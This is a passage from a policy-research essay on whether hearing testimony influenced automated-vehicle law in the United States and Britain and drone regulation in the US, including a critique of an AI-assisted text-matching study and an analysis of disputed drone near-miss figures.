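Studying only famous laws can also mislead researchers, because they will find witnesses who seem to have succeeded and miss others who said similar things about bills that died. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* addresses this problem with a stratified random sample of proposals from the Congress of 1989–90. It measures support by counting sponsors and cosponsors, which can show support growing even for a proposal that never becomes law.

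Burstein's later review, *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, examined tests published in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. According to most of the 19 theories tested, advocacy works through legislators' concern about elections. If those theories are right, a witness who shows that voters fear robotaxis might have more effect than one who presents a lower crash rate.

### Comparing testimony with the text of bills

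Lerner searched the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, for passages that had appeared earlier in testimony. He first sorted the testimony and the sections of the bill by topic, so that stock phrases would not count as shared ideas. He then used an algorithm based on plagiarism detection to find matches, and later extended the method to four major financial bills. Anyone can check a match by reading the two passages. But the method misses ideas that drafters put into their own words, and Lerner acknowledged that it cannot find where an idea began.

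Bosley and colleagues tried to detect reworded ideas with an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini. They tested their method on the nuclear waste bill, using a hearing held on September 26, 2017. Their software listed the differences between the bill as introduced in June 2017 and the version that the committee later reported to the House. The AI model grouped these differences into nine policy changes and decided which of 112 speeches were relevant to each. It then scored each relevant speech from 0 to 3 on how early it raised an idea, how much it added and how closely it matched the change. The three scores were multiplied together, for a maximum of 27.

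Of 1,008 possible pairings between a speech and a change, 96 were relevant and 82 showed some match. In 45 of these, the main connection was the way the speaker framed the problem. Only one involved nearly identical wording. Bosley and colleagues concluded that the hearing had influenced the bill's technical provisions, and that the results supported the view of hearings as sources of information more than as performances.

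Two speeches received the maximum score. The AI model matched one to an exception that would allow temporary waste storage if a decision on a permanent site was "imminent". It matched the other, by Anthony O'Donnell, to a clause preserving the federal government's duty to dispose of the waste.

The September hearing cannot have produced either provision. Both are in *Amendment to H.R. 3053* (2017), dated June 27 and posted by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the amended bill the next day by 49 votes to 4, but did not publish its report until October 19. The hearing took place almost three months after the vote, but Bosley and colleagues relied on the publication dates, which made it look as if the hearing came before the changes. The testimony may have matched the bill because the witnesses had read it.

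O'Donnell could still have influenced the clause through his earlier testimony about the bill, which he gave on April 26 to a subcommittee of Energy and Commerce, not to the committee that held the September hearing. To test this possibility, researchers would have to compare his April testimony with the drafts from before and after it.

The study has other errors that a closer reading of the documents would have caught. It describes a requirement to notify Congress within 30 days and then report annually, but the text in the committee's report requires notice within seven days and reports every month. It also calls O'Donnell a Nevada official, but the witness list in the House Oversight Democrats' *Examining America’s Nuclear Waste Management And Storage* (2017) identifies him as a member of Maryland's Public Service Commission.

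Bosley and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept and plan to check the model's scores against human experts' scores. At 5 to 10 cents for each hearing and bill, the method could cover thousands of cases. It could help researchers find possible matches if someone then checks the dates and the original text. However, their one worked case is not evidence that testimony caused the change in law, because the timing does not fit.

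### Asking legislators and running experiments

Researchers can also ask legislators directly how testimony affects them. In a 2012 survey of 862 American state legislators, only 6 percent said that testimony changes their vote, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Legislative decision-making can be influenced by testimony*. Most said it made them more aware of an issue or led them to take further action, such as research. A study of votes alone would miss these effects. But legislators may not know what influenced them, and some may not want to admit that a witness changed their mind.

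Experiments give better evidence of cause. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Random assignment means that lobbying, party loyalty and news events should affect legislators who received the research and those who didn't about equally, so a consistent difference between the two groups is probably due to the research. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that legislators received about a page of research on each bill and about 15 minutes of discussion covering four bills. For every 20 legislators briefed, one more agreed to cosponsor a bill. He ran the experiment in 2015 and repeated it in the same legislature in 2016.

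The effect may be a different size in Congress, because a televised hearing with rival witnesses differs from a short private briefing. But the result shows that neutral information can change what some legislators publicly support. If testimony has a similar effect, it could decide a close vote without changing the wording of the bill.

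## Whether testimony changed automated vehicle law in the United States and Britain

On February 10, 2026, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, the main federal bill on automated cars. Industry witnesses had testified in the Senate the week before, but the bill's first draft already contained most of what they requested, although a persuasive witness could have mattered in a vote that close. By December 4, neither chamber had passed the bill. Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the parliamentary papers on it show who added its central safety standard.

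### The failed bills of 2017

The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, 2017. It would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. It would also have raised the number of vehicles each manufacturer could put on the road each year without meeting every federal safety standard from 2,500 to 25,000, and eventually to 100,000. Companies would have had to certify to NHTSA how they were addressing safety, but the agency could not have made them wait while it reviewed the certificates.

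Several of these provisions resemble witnesses' requests. Google had wanted the Transportation Secretary to be able to approve new technology, and the larger exemptions served much the same purpose. Preemption addressed the industry's complaint about differing state laws. The certificates were a much weaker version of Cummings's proposal that companies disclose how they test. The rising limit slightly resembles Kalra's plan for gradual deployment, but she wanted more evidence at each stage, whereas the limit rose with time.

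These ideas are probably older than the hearing of February 2017. In September 2016 NHTSA published a policy that asked companies for safety assessments, proposed a division of work between federal and state regulators, and raised the possibility of a higher limit on exemptions. Google's testimony came six months before that policy and could have contributed to it, but the company could also take its views directly to the agency.

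The Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it. Democrats including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey objected that it would override state rules before federal safety standards existed. They also wanted to protect injured people's right to sue. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which made a quick vote harder to defend. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to other legislation that December, and it expired when the Congress ended. Its House sponsors, the Republican Bob Latta and the Democrat Debbie Dingell, tried again in 2020 and 2021 without success, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

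### Where the safety case requirement came from

Latta's new bill in 2026 relied on safety cases. A British public inquiry had recommended that operators of offshore platforms write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers later adapted the method to automated vehicles. The best-known result is UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation. Koopman, who testified to the House in 2023, led the work on the standard.

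A company following UL 4600 starts with a claim, for example that its car yields to pedestrians at night. It breaks the claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and explains why the evidence is enough. The standard lists hazards and topics to cover but sets no maximum crash rate. It also calls for an independent assessment and for "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that can show after deployment that part of the argument was wrong.

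NHTSA discussed UL 4600 when it sought public comment on automated vehicle safety in late 2020. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which outside assessors would have examined companies' safety cases. A United Nations working party had also spent years on an international regulation that uses safety cases. House staff could therefore have taken the idea from many places.

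The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, dated January 5, 2026, would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, which the draft defines as "claims, supported by arguments and evidence". The manufacturer would have to describe the sensors, the backup systems, the conditions in which the car can drive, and the criteria for judging its performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as obeying traffic laws, stopping safely when something fails, and responding to emergency vehicles and school buses.

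This structure closely resembles the one in UL 4600, but the draft does not cite that standard, although it cites another engineering document, SAE International's J3016, for the levels of automation. The draft also uses the phrase "safety performance indicators", though aviation regulators use it too. Under the draft, a safety case need not include these indicators or the company's procedures for checking software updates. The drafters appear to have adopted the engineers' form of argument without the outside check, since the draft requires no independent assessment and NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked.

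The House hearing on the bill took place on January 13 and the Senate hearing on February 4. At the Senate hearing, Waymo's Peña asked for safety cases, a national database of crash and mileage data, and an end to the requirement for manual controls, all of which were already in the January draft. The draft also included several of Farrah's other requests on behalf of the trade association, such as driving competencies, cybersecurity plans and paid service during testing. He wanted the database to leave out minor crashes and protect confidential business information, and the draft already provided for both.

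The industry may well have influenced the draft, but not by testifying at those hearings. The witnesses may have been endorsing provisions that their companies had already discussed with House staff. Koopman's testimony at an earlier hearing, in July 2023, is a more plausible source. It came two and a half years before the draft, and he knew more about safety cases than almost anyone else who testified. But NHTSA had already consulted on safety cases by then, and the draft doesn't credit anyone.

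### What changed between January and February

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, offered a complete replacement for the bill. The replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), is dated February 8, after both hearings. The table compares it with the January draft.

| Subject | January 5 draft | February 8 text | Who had asked for the change |
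|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that would survive | No list | Nine areas, including traffic laws, insurance, consumer protection and congestion | Smith wanted states to keep their powers; Farrah said federal law should complement state law |
| Car dealers | No mention | Two clauses protecting state dealership laws | Nobody on February 4; dealers would benefit |
| Deadline for crash reports | 20 days after the crash or 7 days after the company learns of it, whichever is later | 30 days or 10 days | Unclear; companies would benefit |
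| Contents of crash reports | Include whether the vehicle began its fallback procedure | Item removed | Unclear; companies would benefit |
| Engineering methods in the safety case | Include "verification and validation" | Phrase removed, but an analysis of safety performance added | Unclear; Cummings and Consumer Reports wanted more disclosure |
| Legal status of the software | A bracketed clause treats the system as the driver | Clause removed | Smith argued that the company is the driver |
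| Federal safety standards | No report to Congress | NHTSA must send recommendations within four years | Brooks and Consumer Reports wanted binding standards, not a report |

Smith is the witness most likely to have influenced the bill. He said on February 4 that he could not tell what any draft would override, and four days later the House text had a list of laws that states could keep. But he testified in the Senate, and House members had their own doubts about preemption. Latta had also formally introduced the bill by February 6, when the majority staff described it in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). Some of the changes may therefore date from before Smith's testimony.

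The list also does not resolve his main objection. It protects a state's authority over the operation of vehicles only where this is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system. It would not protect a state that ordered a fleet off the road because its software kept passing school buses, since that order would be based on performance. The text would still stop states from banning the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had written a safety case, even if no official had read the safety case.

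The clauses on car dealers look more like the result of lobbying. Many states forbid manufacturers to sell cars directly to the public, and the February text protects these laws in two places. No dealer testified on February 4. Tesla did, but it sells directly to customers and would not want these laws protected. The National Automobile Dealers Association posted the text on its website, which shows that it was interested in the bill but not that it asked for the wording.

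The changes to the safety case and crash reports mostly made the bill easier for companies to comply with. Companies would still have to analyse safety performance, but the bill would no longer expressly require them to describe verification (checking that engineers built a system to its specification) or validation (checking that the system does what it should on the road). NHTSA would also receive crash reports later, and they would contain less information.

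At the January 13 hearing, Brooks had complained that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. The February text still required them only on request. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also wanted more data at that hearing on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews, after the San Francisco power cut. The database in both versions covers only crashes, so a stalled car that blocked a fire engine without touching it would not be recorded.

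### Three committee votes

Dingell had written the January draft with Latta, but Smart Cities Dive reported that she withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill on February 10. The other opponents also objected to preemption and weak data reporting. Brooks, Smith and Consumer Reports had each raised at least one of these problems, so their evidence may have helped members justify voting no.

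It is harder to show that testimony changed anyone's mind. Dingell had said on January 13 that some groups still had concerns about the draft. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, her remarks for the markup, Dingell (2026) warned that "without strong oversight, gaps in regulation will be exploited", but did not credit a witness or explain why she had withdrawn her support. If she had voted for the bill, it would have advanced by 13 to 10, so her decision did not determine the result, but the bill lost its best-known Democratic supporter.

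The Energy and Commerce Committee approved a less contentious bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1. The contents list of its May 19 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), has no section on safety cases. The text includes versions of seven bills that were separate in February. One would require automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, another would stop companies from suggesting that driver assistance can drive a car by itself, and a third would require manual door releases that work without power.

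The provisions on braking and driver assistance are closer to what Brooks wanted, but safety groups had campaigned for such braking rules for years. The braking bill is named after Magnus White, a 17-year-old cyclist killed by a driver in Colorado in 2023, so his death is a better-documented reason for the bill than testimony.

On May 22 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill with rules for automated trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the committee vote, although its title refers to passage by the House. The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven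 vehicle. The SELF DRIVE Act does not include this comparison with human-driven vehicles.

Farrah had asked Congress to allow driverless trucks to cross state lines. The bill would create a national framework for them. It would require a human operator on board when a vehicle carried certain hazardous materials or mainly children, and it would count the time remote staff spent monitoring a truck as driving time under the limits on working hours. Trucking companies had also lobbied regulators and gone to court to change federal rules, so Farrah's testimony is only one possible source of the framework.

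A clause on the location of remote staff is more closely linked to the hearing. It would require people who drive automated trucks remotely or act as their fallback drivers, and the dispatchers of driverless trucks, to be in the United States. At the hearing fifteen weeks earlier, Peña had told Markey that some of Waymo's remote staff worked in the Philippines. The requirement is fairly distinctive and appeared after the hearing, which suggests a connection. But Markey had written to the companies the day before Peña testified, and unions had their own reasons to want such jobs kept in the country. No witness on the panel had proposed the rule, so if the hearing did matter, it was because Peña's answer embarrassed Waymo.

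On November 6, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the bill and was unlikely to before January. Congress had extended the existing transport law only until December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

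The truck rules are more likely to return than the SELF DRIVE Act. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat who will probably chair the transport committee, said he was not "starting from scratch", citing a lack of time. Campaigners want him to drop the transportation bill, partly because they believe it weakens truck safety and would let untested automated vehicles spread rapidly. No Democratic leader has made a similar promise about the SELF DRIVE Act. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, said in February that it would "take time to get this right".

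### Whether incidents explain NHTSA's rules better

While Congress debated, NHTSA began to change the rules itself, and some of its proposals would remove obstacles for vehicles without manual controls. In March 2026 it proposed to exempt them from rules on windshield wipers, defrosters and the display that shows which gear the car is in, according to Covington (2026). In June it proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance.

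A policy of cutting regulation and years of requests from companies explain the regulator's proposals to relax its rules better than testimony from early 2026 does. Crashes and traffic jams cannot explain them. Waymo and the trade association did ask for the change, but their testimony is an unlikely cause. The Transportation Department had already announced in April 2025 that it would make commercial deployment a priority, and Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without manual controls, had applied for an exemption that September.

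Incidents are a more convincing explanation than testimony for NHTSA's plan to set new requirements. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would seek comments on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and on tests to measure them. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, connected the plan to Waymo cars that had driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Morrison said it was "not acceptable" for emergency crews to have to deal with robotaxis in their way. He hoped to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

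Farrah had asked for required driving competencies in February, and the January House draft listed some. But NHTSA's 2016 policy had already used the phrase "behavioral competencies", so the phrase isn't enough to trace the plan to him. The incidents fit the plan's timing and content better, since the agency was discussing the same failures that companies and cities were reporting. Hearings may have added pressure by making senators' concerns about school buses public.

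Members of Congress responded to incidents too. On July 28 Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, announced a bill on how robotaxis should behave around emergency crews. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, attributed the bill to incidents in which Waymo cars delayed emergency crews, worsened traffic jams and entered construction zones. *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) calls it the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Smith had told senators about firefighters having to move stuck cars, but Mullin, who represents an area just south of San Francisco, could have learned of the problem from his constituents.

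However, incidents do not always lead to rules. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board reported on two fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on driver assistance. It recommended, as Brooks had in January, that NHTSA regulate the technology. NHTSA had not responded by the time Covington reviewed the first half of the year. The rules it was working on mainly concerned driverless cars, which the administration wanted to help get on the road.

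When NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme, in June, it cited outside opinion directly, which is unusual. Companies' comments suggested that few would join, and safety advocates thought the programme would not be comprehensive enough. Although the agency credited these comments, they probably did not cause the withdrawal. The Trump administration had inherited the proposal, never advanced it, and announced a different plan in 2025.

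### Britain's "careful and competent" standard

The framework for the British law came from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. They began a review in 2018 at the government's request, held three public consultations and published a joint report in January 2022. They recommended that each self-driving vehicle have a company legally responsible for how it drives. While the car drove itself, someone in the driving seat would be a "user-in-charge", who would not be liable for its driving but would have to respond if it signalled for help.

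The Automated Vehicles Act uses the division of responsibility and the term "user-in-charge" that the Law Commissions had introduced. The timing and the specific match are strong evidence that the Act drew on the Commissions' work. The Transport Committee's witnesses testified later, so they cannot have been the source.

The Law Commissions also wanted ministers to publish a safety standard that compared automated vehicles with human drivers. They left ministers to set the level because they considered how much risk to accept a political question. In August 2022, two months before the committee's first oral session, the government proposed that automated vehicles be as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver.

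The committee criticised this aim in its 2023 report but failed to change it. Some industry groups partly agreed with the criticism. techUK, a technology trade body, broadly supported the aim but wanted a better definition of "careful and competent". Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, thought a comparison with competent human drivers was not enough, according to International Fleet World's *Law reform vital for self-driving vehicle rollout, say UK MPs*.

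The government introduced its bill in the Lords on November 8, 2023, according to Westminster Brief's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. It replied to the committee 16 days later, in the Transport Committee's *First Special Report* (2023), so ministers had settled the bill's first text before they publicly explained why they disagreed with the committee. They argued that too high a standard could "needlessly delay" improvements in safety, The Independent reported. American companies had made the same argument to Congress about the harm of delay. The government did promise a Statement of Safety Principles, a legal document that officials would use to assess vehicles, the House of Commons Transport Committee noted.

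As introduced, clause 2 of the bill required ministers to write those principles so that road safety in Great Britain would be better with automated vehicles than without them. It did not mention careful and competent drivers, an omission that could have mattered. For example, if the average driver had 10 crashes per million miles and a careful one had 6, automated cars with 8 would improve road safety if they replaced average drivers, but would still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

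Members of the House of Lords tried to close this gap. Lord Liddle, a Labour peer, proposed replacing "acceptably safe standard" in clause 1 with a level of safety equivalent to that of "a careful and competent human driver". He wrote in his explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, that this would rule out cars only as safe as the average driver. For the committee stage on January 10, 2024, Lord Tunnicliffe proposed an amendment that would have added the careful driver standard to clause 2, and three other peers wanted road safety to be "significantly better for all road users", according to UK Parliament's list of amendments.

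The minister, Lord Davies of Gower, then moved the change himself. His amendment 3 added a requirement that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to UK Parliament. It kept the existing requirement for better road safety overall, so the principles must now meet both tests. The Lords accepted it without a vote on February 6; the only vote at that stage concerned an advisory council, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill to undergo further scrutiny in the Lords*. The wording is now in section 2 of the Act.

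In Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), one peer who supported the amendment called it "a high standard but not an infinite standard". He said it reflected the Law Commissions' report by excluding drivers who were distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified. He also accepted that an automated vehicle would eventually kill somebody, and wanted a standard that could withstand such a death.

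The peers' amendments probably persuaded the government to put the standard into law, but the government had already chosen it. Lord Davies had told the Lords that the principles would follow the aim of matching a careful and competent driver, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 7 Lord Davies of Gower contributions to the Automated Vehicles Bill*. Without the amendment, a later minister could have dropped the aim without asking Parliament to change the Act. Another of his amendments, in the list UK Parliament published beforehand, required ministers to consult manufacturers' groups, among others, on the principles.

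UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate* records that an MP read the Transport Committee's criticism of the standard to the Commons committee on the bill. The criticism gave opponents an authoritative source to quote, but the MPs did not change the level of safety that the law required.

The Act also postponed much of the dispute over what "careful and competent" means. In June 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the Statement of Safety Principles should contain and how to measure safety. It planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027. Witnesses who had failed to get a more precise definition into the Act could use this written consultation to try to influence the principles.

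### Procedure and politics

Britain's record is easier to follow, but it shows little testimony being adopted directly. The government rejected, in a written reply, the Transport Committee's clearest safety proposal. Peers did get new wording into the bill, but they were legislators rather than witnesses, and they were asking for the government's own standard. In the United States, testimony might have influenced the list of protected state laws and the rule on remote truck staff, but neither is law and no document shows who requested them.

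Much of this difference in the evidence is due to procedure. British amendments carry the name of the member who proposed them and often a note explaining their purpose, and ministers defend or reject them in a published debate. In Congress, the House subcommittee received the February substitute as 31 pages of new text under one member's name. A staff memo from two days earlier summarised the original bill but didn't identify who had asked for what. American regulators keep a fuller public record than Congress does, because they publish proposed rules, collect comments and respond to them, as NHTSA did when it withdrew AV STEP.

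Procedure is a weaker explanation for why Britain has a law and the United States does not. A British government with a Commons majority can usually pass its bill, while an American one needs agreement between two chambers. But members of the same House voted 62 to 2 for a bill that included rules on automated trucks and 12 to 11 for one on automated cars. The truck rules were a small part of a bill that funded roads in every state, and existing law already let the federal government override many state rules on truck safety. The SELF DRIVE Act had to win support on its own, and it would take new power from the states.

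Britain had no comparable fight over state powers. The Law Commissions had spent more than three years consulting companies, lawyers and safety groups before MPs began their inquiry, and those consultations were the best chance to get a different system of legal responsibility. By the time Stilgoe and the other witnesses gave evidence to the Transport Committee in late 2022, the main choices left were how safe the cars had to be and when the government would introduce the bill.

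## Drones: disputed risk figures and the rules that followed

Congress has changed the law more for drones than for self-driving cars. In 2018 it ended an exemption that had kept most hobby flying outside federal rules, and most drones heavier than 250 grams must now broadcast an identification number and their position. Rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight were overdue in December 2026. Witnesses had asked for measures similar to all three. But many early hearings focused on police surveillance and foreign competition, and the collision figures were poor.

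Drone operators normally have to keep the drone in view so that they can avoid other aircraft, but in flight beyond visual line of sight they cannot see it. John Villasenor, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained in March 2015 that a person can fly this way by watching live video from the drone, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). A drone can also fly itself within a few feet of its owner, so whether a drone is automated is a separate issue from whether its operator can see it.

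Remote identification works somewhat like a number plate. The drone broadcasts its number, position and height by radio, along with the location of the operator or the take-off point. Police can use the number to find the registered owner.

### Privacy and competition before collisions

The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on police drones and privacy on March 20, 2013. The hearing record, *The Future of Drones in America* (2013), lists four witnesses, none from the FAA. Benjamin Miller, who managed drones for a sheriff's office in Colorado, said his team had flown 185 hours on just over 40 missions in four years. It had surveyed a landfill for $200, a job that cost nearly $10,000 with a crewed aircraft.

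Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worried that cheaper surveillance would become more common and that American privacy law did little to prevent this. Amie Stepanovich of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wanted police to get a warrant except in emergencies. She also wanted a ban on untargeted surveillance and public reports on how operators planned to use their drones. Calo was wary of a national law aimed only at drones, because the gaps in privacy law affected other technologies too.

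Michael Toscano, head of the industry's trade association, predicted 70,000 new jobs within three years of drones gaining regular access to US airspace. He avoided the word "drone" because of its "hostile connotation". The chairman, Patrick Leahy, told him senators would decide for themselves what to call the aircraft.

Safety had a larger place at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on January 15, 2014. The witnesses were Michael Huerta, the head of the FAA; Missy Cummings; a Yamaha executive; and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the committee's *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy* (2014). Huerta (2014), in *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy*, named two problems for the FAA to solve: how drones would detect and avoid other aircraft, and how they would fly safely after losing the radio link to their pilots. But he said the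 agency had no power over what people used drones for, so he could do little about the senators' privacy concerns. Dianne Feinstein described a drone that had flown outside her home, and Cory Booker said drones put him "between my Star Trek aspirations and my Terminator fears", as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Considers Rules for Domestic Drones* (2014) recounts. The trade press focused instead on the U.S. falling behind in commercial drones, as in AIN's *U.S. Is Lagging on Commercial UAS, Witnesses Tell Senate* (2014).

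Cummings wanted the country to move faster on drones, though she told senators in 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready. In *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy*, Cummings (2014) acknowledged that drones had crashed more often per flight hour than any other type of aircraft over the previous 20 years. But she said they were improving quickly, were on average better pilots than she was, and were now "25% safer" than general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying.

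Her comparison at least accounted for exposure, since it used accidents per 100,000 flight hours. But the drone was the Predator, a large military aircraft that trained crews fly remotely. Its record is weak evidence of how safely a beginner would fly a small quadcopter. The accident rate also mainly counts crashes of the drone itself, while airline pilots were worried about drones hitting their planes.

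Competition became more prominent over the next year. The full title of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's December 2014 hearing, *U.S. Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, included the word "Competitiveness". At a Senate hearing on March 24, 2015, Paul Misener of Amazon complained that the FAA had taken more than half a year to let the company test a delivery drone outdoors, and by then Amazon had replaced that model with a better one. He said no other country had made Amazon wait more than one or two months. Amazon wanted its drones to fly 10 miles or more, well out of sight, and Misener asked the FAA to start proposing rules for such flights at once.

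Margaret Gilligan of the FAA replied that engineers had not yet fully solved the problem of detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and that America had more small planes at low altitude than many other countries. Misener acknowledged that no country where Amazon had distribution facilities yet allowed commercial deliveries by drone. His complaint was good evidence that the FAA approved tests slowly, but not that deliveries would be safe.

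Economic forecasts were easier to quote than collision rates. At a House hearing that November, a member cited a prediction of $82 billion in growth and 100,000 jobs over ten years (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2015). The prediction came from Toscano's association, which also had a witness on the panel.

### What counts as a near miss

The House aviation subcommittee's hearing on October 7, 2015, was mainly about collisions. The FAA had received 238 reports of drones in 2014 and more than 600 so far in 2015, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Ensuring Aviation Safety in the Era of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015). The chairman, Frank LoBiondo, called them "sightings" and warned that some might be birds or lawful flights. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat, then described the 600 as reports of "near misses".

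Richard Hanson of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, said the number of near misses was in the dozens. His organisation had examined 764 FAA records and found 27 explicit near misses or close calls (3.5 percent), according to AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare*. The academy's *AMA Responds to the FAA’s Drone Sighting Report* points out that the records also included military crashes and a UFO sighting.

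The Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College reached a very different result. Its *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* classed 327 of 921 incidents, or 36 percent, as close encounters, according to Robohub's *New report offers comprehensive study of the risks drones pose to aircraft*. The two studies used overlapping but not identical records, and their methods differed. Hanson's group counted a near miss only if the person reporting it used that term or similar words, or described evasive action. The Bard study considered how close the aircraft had come. Tim Canoll, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told the House about a drone that passed 100 to 200 feet under an airliner's wing near Seattle. The hobbyists' method could leave out such an incident if the pilot reported the distance without calling it a near miss.

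Distance is also hard to judge from a cockpit. A one-foot-wide drone at 150 feet looks as large as a three-foot-wide one at 450 feet, so a pilot who doesn't know a drone's size cannot easily tell how far away it is. The hobbyists, who wanted to avoid new rules, had an interest in a low count, and the pilots in a high one. Neither group could check most reports, because nobody had found the drone involved.

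The trend in drone sightings was also disputed. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *An Analysis of the FAA’s March 2016 UAS Sightings* (2016) said that sightings "appear to be on the decline". It compared the 764 records from November 13, 2014 to August 20, 2015 with 582 new ones up to January 31, 2016. But the second period was much shorter, and the daily average rose about 30 percent, from 2.7 reports to 3.5. Reports may have fallen from a summer peak, but a comparison between summer and winter would not show a lasting decline.

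### Why sightings are not a risk rate

Suppose pilots report 50 drone sightings in a year with 100,000 drone flights near airports, and 100 sightings the next year, when there are 400,000 flights. The number of sightings has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000 flights.

Witnesses and members cited an industry estimate of 700,000 drones sold in 2015, up 63 percent in a year. Later, Popular Science's *96 percent of pilot-reported drone sightings are totally benign* compared 1,270 newly released sightings, 44 of them near misses or close calls, with 770,000 registered operators. That is about 1.6 sightings per 1,000 operators, but the ratio doesn't measure collision risk, because some operators fly far more than others, some never register, and many flights take place nowhere near an aircraft.

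Pilots can also pass very close to a drone without noticing it, and so not report it. Canoll showed the subcommittee a video of a white drone that was almost invisible against the sky, and explained that cockpit collision-warning systems would not detect a drone without a transponder. The count of sightings includes some harmless objects and leaves out some close passes, and nobody knows which error is larger.

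Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor at Stanford, told the subcommittee that risk depends on how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do. Radar data showed that the chance of meeting another aircraft was negligible over large parts of the country and many times higher elsewhere. A useful rate would therefore require counts of drone flights by height and location.

In early 2017 the FAA said it had not confirmed any collision between a civilian aircraft and a civilian drone, according to General Aviation News' *As drone sales soar majority of reports remain simple sightings* (2017). That September a hobby drone hit an Army helicopter near New York, and in January 2025 another damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Drones can also do harm without hitting anything, which a collision rate would miss. In 2015 James Hubbard of the US Forest Service warned the House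 about drones near wildfires. He reported 21 incursions that year, up from four, and said 12 had stopped aircraft from making their first attack on a fire.

British figures have similar limits. The UK Airprox Board, which assesses reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, recorded 6 cases involving drones in 2014 and 125 in 2018. Its experts grade the danger of each case, which makes the data more useful than a raw list of reports. But they usually have only the pilot's account, and they don't know how many drones were flying.

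### Bird strikes and collision tests

There were too few drone collisions to count, so in 2016 Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, used American bird-strike records to estimate the danger from a two-kilogram drone. They expected one collision that damaged an aircraft for every 1.87 million years of drone flying time.

The Mercatus estimate assumes that drones meet aircraft about as often as birds do. If a million drones each fly for ten hours a year, they accumulate about 1,140 years of flight time annually. At the estimated rate, they would damage an aircraft about once every 1,600 years. If drones were a thousand times more likely than birds to meet an aircraft, for example because their owners flew them near airports to film, they would damage one about every 20 months. Birds also try to avoid aircraft, which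 most hobby drones cannot do.

The effect of a collision was just as uncertain in 2015. Kochenderfer said that a popular DJI Phantom weighed less than a third as much as a Canada goose, the kind of bird that brought down a US Airways flight in 2009. He thought the drone would probably do less damage to an engine than the geese had, but he knew of no test. Canoll pointed out that drone batteries are dense and heavy.

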